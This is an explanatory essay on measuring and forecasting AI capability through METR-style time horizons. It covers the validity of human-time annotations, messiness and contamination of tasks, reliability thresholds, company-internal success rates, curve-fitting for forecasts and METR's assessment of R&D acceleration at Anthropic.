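3. For each AI model, find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, then use the curve to find the annotation that corresponds to it.

If an AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks of difficulty 4, and the curve reaches 4 at 90 minutes, the model's anchored capability is 90 minutes. BRIDGE, which extends METR's human times to other benchmarks, follows the same steps but uses a straight line instead of a curve. If difficulty really is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a straight line can give poor time estimates in that range. A curve can't give precise estimates there either, because nearly the same difficulty corresponds to many different times.

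Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for deciding whether an anchored scale means what it appears to mean. The table adds a possible check for each.

| Question | Possible check | METR's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the real work of interest? | Compare results on the tasks with results at work | Assumed, not tested |
| Do one ability and one difficulty predict success well enough? | See whether a second ability improves predictions on unseen tasks | Assumed, not tested |
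| Does the annotation mean the same thing on every task, and is it accurate? | Time several people with similar experience on each task | Assumed; experts supplied the times for 29% of tasks |
| Does the annotation predict difficulty? | Plot difficulty against the annotation | Strongly overall, weakly from 2 to 30 minutes |
| Is the relationship the same along the whole scale? | Look for changes in the slope of the curve | No, because of the flat stretch |

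Two plots help answer the last two questions. The first, the time-to-difficulty conversion plot, shows each task's estimated difficulty against human time, with a curve fitted to the points. A reference line shows the slope at which human time explains half the variation in difficulty. Time is a weak guide to difficulty where the curve is flatter than this line. Where the curve's slope changes, equal ratios of time no longer correspond to equal steps in difficulty.

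The second is the conditional success plot, which shows the chance of success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, across AI models in order of release. If length predicts difficulty well, the seven curves are far apart. In Model 2's version, the curves for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so an AI model whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has improved only a little at any length. Designers have to draw this plot from a flexible model, because the baseline assumes the curves are evenly spaced and would hide the problem.

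These checks matter most when evaluators add longer tasks to a suite, because the nearly straight relationship above 30 minutes may not continue beyond 30 hours. If difficulty hardly rises between a day and a week of human time, a small improvement could move horizons from one to the other, whereas if it rises unusually fast, horizons could seem to stall while AI keeps improving. In other fields, human time may not be the best annotation. Nguyen and Fithian mention robotics as a field where designers would need to choose the annotation carefully.

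### Difficulties with no common unit

All of these methods assume that tasks can be placed on a single scale of difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* disputes this. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring a huge number and persuading a head of state to end a war are hard in different ways. The essay argues that even within software, the ability to build a web page may be weak evidence of the ability to invent a new kind of neural network.

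The objection is strongest against a universal scale. Within a narrower set of tasks, one number can still predict success well, as it does on METR's suite. The essay accepts that a measure can be predictive without corresponding to any basic feature of intelligence, but finds the case for time horizons weak. One commenter suggests that measures that don't describe differences between people may still work for AI. For example, working memory limits much human thinking but might matter little in a system that can hold far more text at once.

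A single number also hides differences between models that can change their ranking, depending on how the scores are weighted. Suppose one model scores 80% on programming and 40% on vision, while another scores 50% and 75%. With equal weights, the second model leads by 62.5% to 60%. If programming counts twice as much as vision, the first leads by 67% to 58%. Neither weighting is more correct in general, so which model is better depends on what it will be used for.

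The weights can also change unintentionally. Lewis warns that if most new benchmarks test programming, a model that is especially good at it will rise above the earlier trend of a general index, partly because the meaning of the index has shifted. A designer can limit this by fixing the mix of skills in advance and publishing separate results for each. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends looking at which problems a model has newly solved. If a score jumps by 20 points on a 300-problem benchmark, the model may have improved at mathematics in general or learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. Only a general improvement would be a good reason to expect gains elsewhere.

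## Testing whether the metric reflects real work

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* checks the metric using only results from METR's own tasks. These checks can show that models do worse as those tasks get longer, but not that a model with a ten-hour horizon could do ten hours of somebody's job. The second claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a number measures what people take it to measure. A metric can give consistent results without being valid in this sense. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the test, and the best source for an AI metric is the work that its tasks are supposed to represent.

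### What repeatable measurement leaves out

The features that make a long, regular trend possible also narrow what the trend represents. Automatic scoring is the clearest example. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 attempts, so if an expert needed half an hour to review each one, scoring a single model would take 500 hours. A program takes almost no expert time and applies the same rule to every model, but it can check only what its designer could specify in advance.

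Self-contained tasks let evaluators give every model the same starting files, even when the tests are years apart, but the model never has to find out what a colleague meant or deal with someone else's changes. Using one success threshold gives each model a single number, which is easy to plot but doesn't show what happens when the model fails.

One of METR's longest tasks shows how much a task's designer may have to decide in advance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes it in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The task is to write a program that processes payments and catches duplicates across time zones and currencies, and people took almost 24 hours on average. The specification is 3,000 words long, so someone had already decided which payments count as duplicates and how to convert the currencies. In a company, a programmer might spend much of the project finding that out. Lee makes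 the same point about workplaces in general, where it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change, and people can disagree about whether the result is good.

### Unrealistic tasks

METR's researchers described this problem before their critics did. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones:

- A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements.
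- The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require it to economise on a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

To test whether the differences between its tasks and real work matter, METR listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as a changing environment. It gave each task that takes people at least a minute one point for each factor present. Witkin points out that no model in the resulting chart succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this should have been METR's main result, since those tasks are the most realistic.

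The 30% figure matters more for the level of capability than for its growth. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. If that continues, messiness will delay when models reach a given level without changing the doubling time. But the tasks covered a limited range of messiness. They averaged about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. The test therefore can't show whether the trend holds for the messiest work, and it predates the models of 2026.

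Witkin raises a separate concern about contamination. Around 34% of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main source of longer tasks, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven consist of tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks are public but the solutions aren't. A model may have seen some of this material in training, although that doesn't prove it memorised the answers. Evaluators could check for memorisation by comparing success rates on public and private tasks of equal length. If the difference grew from one generation of models to the next, part of the measured growth would come from memorisation.

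His objection to the way METR paid its human testers is less convincing. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded working slowly, but METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. On a task with an average time of four hours, someone earning $80 an hour would get a $160 bonus for success (half the hourly rate times the average time) and another $320 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would add $80 but put the $320 at risk. Testers with no chance of being fastest still had a reason to go slowly, so some bias could remain. If that bias were uniform across tasks, it would barely change the doubling time, as ErnestScribbler found.

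Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, all of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. These projects were very well specified, which fits the idea that the clarity of a task matters as much as its length. They are also successes that drew attention, so they don't show how often agents fail at similar projects.

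#### Work that passes the tests but not the review

Even on realistic problems, automated tests may pass work that a person would reject. The summary *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, because of poor code quality and broken project conventions. A change that counts as solved in the benchmark may therefore not be ready to use. The rejections don't mark a firm limit on ability, though, because agents might fix many of these faults if a reviewer pointed them out, as programmers do.

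A stricter standard can reduce a time horizon much more than a pass rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and reviewers reject one in five of its passing solutions at every task length. The model now has to pass the automatic tests 62.5% of the time for reviewers to accept half of its work, which lowers its horizon to 33 minutes. If reviewers reject half of the passing solutions, even a 100% pass rate on the tests yields only 50% acceptance, and the model has no 50% horizon.

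### Other domains

METR's tasks are almost all about software, so a horizon measured on them may not apply to other work. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gives chess as an extreme example. Judged by chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, though they could do hardly any other work that takes people that long. On the OSWorld benchmark of computer use, people took a median of 112 seconds per task, and the best AI system in May 2025 scored 42.5%. If all the tasks were of median length and the slope were 0.6, that score would imply a horizon of about 80 seconds, compared with around an hour on METR's tasks at the time.

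In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Kwa and Cheng made this comparison systematically for mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use and driving. In mid-2025, time horizons in software and reasoning were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving system improved more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. The data for most of these fields are rougher than METR's own, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single field's growth rate.

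Slower growth matters more to a forecaster than a shorter horizon. A horizon 64 times shorter is six doublings behind, or two years if both series double every four months. But if the software horizon doubles three times a year and the driving horizon 0.6 times, the ratio between them grows more than fivefold every year, so no fixed correction can convert one forecast into the other. In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that tasks closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor and improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected them to improve more slowly.

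For some kinds of work, task length may not be a useful measure at all. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time predicts model success only weakly across a broad set of economic tasks. When the relationship is that weak, the time horizon is very sensitive to small changes in success rate. With a slope of 0.1, a model that completes 60% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 17 hours, while one that completes 65% has a horizon of 73 hours, so a gain of five percentage points roughly quadruples the horizon. Reporting the success rate on a fixed sample of such tasks would be less striking but far more informative.

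### Success half the time

A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to dependable work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus argues that the main weakness of generative AI is reliability, which a chart with a 50% success threshold doesn't address. He notes that the 80% version shows much shorter tasks, and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. Ho thinks real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more, though he is unsure what the right figure is in general.

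What counts as reliable enough depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes for a task and 10 minutes to check an agent's attempt, and does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. With a 50% success rate, the average cost is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes of human time, a saving of 20. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 70 and the agent is a waste of time. An agent saves time when

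success rate > checking time / time to do the task

so the break-even point is 17% in the first case and 67% in the second. This assumes that the check catches every error. When nobody checks, or a missed error is expensive, the necessary rate can be far higher. An agent that succeeds at each of ten dependent steps 80% of the time completes all ten only 11% of the time, and it would need 99% per step to reach 90%.

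An 80% horizon therefore addresses only part of Marcus's objection. It doesn't measure whether a user could tell which fifth of the attempts had failed, or how serious those failures would be. Running the agent again wouldn't help much either, because repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way.

METR's suite has less room left at an 80% or 95% success rate than Marcus claims. Switching to 80% adds only about two doublings, and the suite can't support a measurement at 95%. Marcus also argues that success at software is weak evidence of general ability. He made a checkable prediction on this point, guessing that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs.

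### Judgement

Work without an answer key, such as choosing a research direction, is the hardest to include in a metric. When a program can check the result, developers can train models with automatic rewards, which has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics. A metric built from such tasks may therefore overstate progress on other kinds of work.

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement, alongside new long tasks, in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

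Still, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is a little odd that a design can be near or above the bar when none was useful, but perhaps competent designs still fall short of what METR would spend money on. These ratings are ordinal, so a forecaster can't derive a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

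Small samples make this worse. If researchers judged 20 designs and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14%. Reviewers also have their own tastes and might reject designs that would have worked. Evaluators can at least measure those tastes by mixing in designs written by people and hiding who wrote each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but says much more work is needed.

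Interviews at OpenAI suggest a similar gap between carrying out research and choosing what to research. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers were relying on memory and have a stake in the answer, but they were describing real research rather than a proxy for it.

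### Use inside companies

Records from AI companies let us compare horizons with the tasks employees delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports agents' success rates on its researchers' tasks from January to July, grouped by how long each task would probably take a person. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded unclear cases. A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

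OpenAI's November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimates that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He also converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons, which are about six hours, or 41 times the Google figure, and about nine hours, or 33 times the OpenAI figure.

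The two sides of the comparison differ in almost every respect.

| | METR's suite | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, the same for every model | Whatever researchers delegate at the time |
| Human time | Measured or estimated for skilled people new to the task | Estimated |
| Judge of success | A program | An AI classifier |
| Unclear outcomes | Few, because the scoring rule decides | Excluded in the September report |

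The difference in human time could explain much of the gap. Naam says an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such experts, the gap could shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and correcting by those ratios would shrink the gap to a factor of between 2 and 7. But those ratios come from four problems, and OpenAI defines its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, so it isn't clear that the whole correction applies.

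The benchmark figure of nine hours is also partly an extrapolation, since it is more than twice the highest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart, which is four hours for Mythos Preview. By his rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling, a factor of 33 corresponds to 25 points. That is too large to be ordinary error in a model's score, though the conversion may not hold for tasks this long. So there is probably a real gap, but its size is uncertain.

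#### Is the gap growing?

Naam's more important claim for forecasting is that horizons grow much more slowly at work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Taking the middle of each band as its length (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a straight line through the log-odds gives these horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
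| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Both results come from the same four numbers. Success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length and limited growth in the 80% horizon. The 80% values are also extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have tripled by October. Data from these two bands of task length can't show whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is growing, and a claim that the 80% horizon is growing slowly needs support from data on short tasks.

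Any such trend is harder to interpret when people change what they delegate. OpenAI puts success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If tasks were split evenly between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If researchers then gave agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns such changes may account for part of the gain. The rate can also understate improvement, since researchers who trust a new model may give it harder problems.

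Success rates vary between kinds of work, which is a reason to be cautious about single horizons. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for creating training and evaluation environments. With a slope of 0.6, the difference between 79% and 25% is as large as the effect of making a task 16 times longer. Some of this difference may come from task length, because checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing a serving system.

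Agents can be useful even when their success rates are low. In one OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. People who can check an agent's work and step in may benefit a great deal from one that often fails when working alone.

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which also suggests large effects on research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's data, put the plausible speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The finding counts against the view that benchmark gains have no practical consequences. But the estimate concerns easily measured tasks, so it has the same disputed weakness as the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the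 80% figure.

### Checks a designer can run

A designer can test a metric on a sample of finished work from a real organisation. The sample should be random and drawn before anyone knows which tasks agents can do. Employees record how long each task took them. Evaluators then restore the files to their earlier state, give the agent the original request and compare its success rate with the rate predicted from the benchmark. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6 should complete 88% of one-hour tasks. If it completes 60%, its horizon on this work is about 1.6 hours, or a sixth of the published horizon. With 100 tasks, the standard error of that 60% is about 5 points. Repeating the test with the next model would show whether the ratio between the two horizons is stable, which matters more for a forecast than its size.

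A designer can have experts review a random sample of the attempts that passed the tests. The sample should include unlabelled work by people, because reviewers reject some of that too. If they accept 50% of the model's passing solutions and 80% of the human ones, the model's acceptance rate is 63% of the human rate, so reporting only that half of its solutions were rejected would exaggerate its shortfall. The designer should repeat the review for each generation of models. A constant rejection rate changes the level of the trend, while a rising one means that models are improving faster at passing tests than at doing the work.

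A second domain is most informative if the original metric seems likely to fail there, as with visual work or tasks without automatic scoring. Before calculating horizons in that domain, the designer has to check that success rates fall as tasks take humans longer. METR's minimum slope of 0.25 is one possible rule. If the domain fails the check, its success rates are still worth publishing next to the original domain's horizon.

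Comparisons with use data need the same models, months and success threshold on both sides, and human completion times from people of similar experience. Companies can reduce the effect of changes in what users delegate by reporting success separately for each kind of work and giving each kind the same weight in every period. They should also state how many outcomes were unclear. If an agent succeeded in 46% of the clear cases but 30% of all cases were unclear, its true success rate could be between 32% and 62%.

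## Making a forecast from the metric

A forecaster with a long series of scores can extend it into the future in five steps:

1. Choose which models to include, for instance only those that set a record on release.
2. Choose how far back the series goes.
3. Choose a curve. For time horizons the usual choice is a straight line through the logarithms, which means a constant doubling time.
4. Fit the curve and find the date at which it reaches the value of interest.
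5. State the error in the starting level and the error in the growth rate separately.

The two errors need separate figures because only the second one grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose the question is when a model will reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours, a working month. Claude Mythos Preview, which came out on April 7, 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. For a current horizon h, a target T and a doubling time d, the formula is:

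time needed = d × log₂(T / h)

The target is 10.4 times the current horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it will reach the target in 13.5 months, in May 2027. If it doubles every 7 months, it will take 23.7 months, until March 2028.

The starting level is uncertain too. With a 4-month doubling time, the wait is about 17 months if the starting level is 8.5 hours and about 6 months if it is 55 hours. Combining both uncertainties gives a range of 6 to 30 months. The early end falls in October 2026 and already looks wrong, because the horizons reported in November for public models were about a work week.

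An error in the starting horizon moves every forecast date by the same number of months. If the true starting horizon is half the estimate, each target is reached one doubling time later, whether the target is a week or a year of work. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach the target. Forecasts that assume doubling times of 4 and 7 months differ by about 10 months for a target 3.4 doublings away and by 30 months for a target ten doublings away.

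In ErnestScribbler's results, a shared error in METR's human timings amounts to a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or almost 5 months at the 4-month pace. The doubling time changes by less than 10%, which shifts a 13.5-month forecast by at most 1.4 months. The larger error affects a forecast of when a model can do work that really takes people a month, but it cancels out in a forecast of when METR's published figure will pass 167 hours, because the same bias affects the start and the target.

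### Which doubling time to use

Published doubling times range from three months to seven, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Doubling time | What it was fitted to | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's first suite, models from 2019 to 2025 | 23 months |
| 131 days | Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 14.6 months |
| 89 days | Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 9.9 months |
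| 4.3 months | ECI scores since September 2024, at 5 points per doubling | 14.5 months |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update, with longer tasks | 12.2 months |

The 207-day doubling time comes from the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. At that rate, horizons grow 3.4-fold each year, compared with 17-fold for a doubling time of 89 days. The 207-day figure is steadier because it draws on a longer series, but it averages over years when developers built models quite differently. The 89-day figure rests on two years of releases, and METR published it before the correction that lowered its estimates for recent models.

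Several later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. Newsroom America gives that figure for METR's chart before the November update. Combining the 14 ECI points a year measured by Epoch AI with the rule of thumb in Naam of five points per doubling gives nearly the same figure. The 3.6 months in the last row is a second-hand figure from a news report. Four months is therefore a reasonable central value for a forecast made in late 2026, with 89 days and 207 days as alternatives to try.

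The choice of models also matters. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. One included only models that set a record on release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used a value for every day, either carrying the last record forward or interpolating linearly between records. Daily values keep periods with many releases from counting more than quiet ones, and interpolating keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions.

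### Faster or slower than exponential

The doubling time might not stay constant. It could shrink if better models speed up AI research and so bring the next model sooner. A system with at least even odds of success on every task human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must therefore have grown faster than exponentially at some point before. Longer tasks may also require few new skills beyond a certain length, since someone who can run a six-month project can probably run a one-year project.

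Those who expect a slowdown point to causes of growth that developers can't repeat. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Suppose a developer with a training budget of 100 units raises its spending on reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 10. That increase costs 9 units, but the next tenfold increase costs 90, almost as much as the whole original budget. A single large training run can also bring gains forward from later years. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd raises the possibility that this happened with Mythos Preview. He notes that the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger.

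The following table starts from 16 hours and a first doubling of 4 months. Each later doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more.

| Target | Constant | 10% shorter each time | 10% longer each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| About eight working years | 40 months | 26 months | 64 months |

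The choice of curve matters less than the uncertainty about the starting level for the nearest target, but more than anything else in the calculation for the furthest. The version with shrinking doubling times also reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months, because the doubling times (4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on) add up to 40. That date is a property of the formula, not a prediction that the horizon will become infinite.

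### Letting past predictions choose the curve

Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. In the curves' formulas, y is the score and t is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | Can change pace once |
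| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speeds up if p is above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For time horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon in hours, so the straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means its doubling time keeps shrinking.

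To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores of the next six months. It then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. To test how robust the curves' ranking was, it dropped one observation at a time and checked whether a different curve came first.

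Epoch AI ran this test on four metrics: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, the reasoning split predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't establish a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

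WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI suggests this as one possible reason WeirdML shows no acceleration, but warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The other three metrics consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so the acceleration may be specific to that kind of work.

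The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first ones that September. Although the split describes that change of method well, it can't predict the next one.

### How soon a change of pace becomes visible

Suppose a developer's index scores rise by 14 points a year and the pace then doubles to 28. The developer releases a model about every five weeks, and each score is typically 2 points above or below the trend. If the old pace is known exactly, the error in the estimate of the new pace shrinks as follows.

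| Models since the change | Time covered | Standard error of the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 months | 14 points a year |
| 6 | 6 months | 4.8 points a year |
| 9 | 9.6 months | 2.6 points a year |
| 12 | 13 months | 1.7 points a year |

With three models, the error is as large as the change. With six, the extra 14 points a year are almost three times the error, so the acceleration is fairly clear. It takes about nine models to establish a rise in pace of only 40%, or 5.6 points a year.

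An analyst working with real data also has to estimate when the change happened, and the date chosen can determine the result. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's estimates from the spring of 2026. If the break is placed at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is placed at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Todd's possible explanations for that model's score include a fluke and Anthropic catching up after a period of lagging on the ECI.

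This kind of test needs a scale that stays informative well before and well after the change. Single benchmarks rarely stay informative that long, and METR's horizons were unreliable above 16 hours for most of 2026. A stitched index can cover the whole period because new benchmarks take over as old ones saturate. Its arbitrary units don't affect the test, since changing the zero point or the size of a point leaves the ratio between two growth rates the same. But the ratio changes if equal steps on the index stand for unequal gains. Ho and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data and concluded that a stitched scale can be used to detect rapid accelerations.

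### METR's report on Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR applied the method to a real company, Anthropic, which maintains its own version of the ECI. This version, called AECI, includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

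Anthropic had finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included the newer models. Outsiders who see only public releases would probably detect such a change later.

Other choices change the estimate more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A company that is catching up would also speed up more than the frontier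 does. If the frontier rises 14 points a year and a company that has stayed 5 points behind closes the gap within a year, that company gains 19 points, 1.4 times its previous pace, while the frontier moves no faster than before.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by a different method. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump makes the rest of the line less steep. One of METR's reported caveats is that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that uses that period as its baseline. However, Rodriguez also says that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

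The cause is harder to establish than the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributes most of the present acceleration to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. These views don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster. But they would lead to different forecasts, because a speed-up from AI could cause further speed-ups, while one from spending lasts only as long as spending keeps growing at the faster rate.

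METR's overall judgement, a doubling that could be anything from 1.3 to 3 times, also rests on evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers can still assess the benchmark result of 1.9, which on its own is better evidence that the acceleration is real than of its exact size.

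#### A threshold of two years in one

The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. By that point, the company plans to monitor its own AI development more closely and to have made its models harder to steal. Its public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

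No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true value is about equally likely to be above or below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

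A company that waits for the lower end of the interval to pass 2 could be well beyond the threshold for months before acting. If it acts when the upper end passes 2, it will sometimes take precautions too early. The company needs to state in its policy which of these errors it prefers. It also needs to define the normal pace, because a gain of 28 points a year is twice a baseline of 14 but only 1.4 times a baseline of 20.

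### How earlier forecasts fared

METR's original trend turned out to be too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and a 7-month doubling time predicts about 3 hours a year later. Opus 4.6 then had a measured horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. The same extrapolation puts a one-month horizon in mid-2029, two years later than the estimate from Mythos Preview with a 4-month doubling time. Kwa and colleagues had pointed out that growth since 2024 looked faster, but they had data from few models at the time.

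Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about when AI would replace most workers, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The study is still of little use for predicting that date, but its evidence against the aggressive forecasts is weaker now because it depended on the slower trend.

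An expert panel was also too cautious. Its median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview came close to that when METR added it to the chart on May 8, with almost eight months to go. The version of the chart in Naam shows four hours, which would already exceed the forecast.

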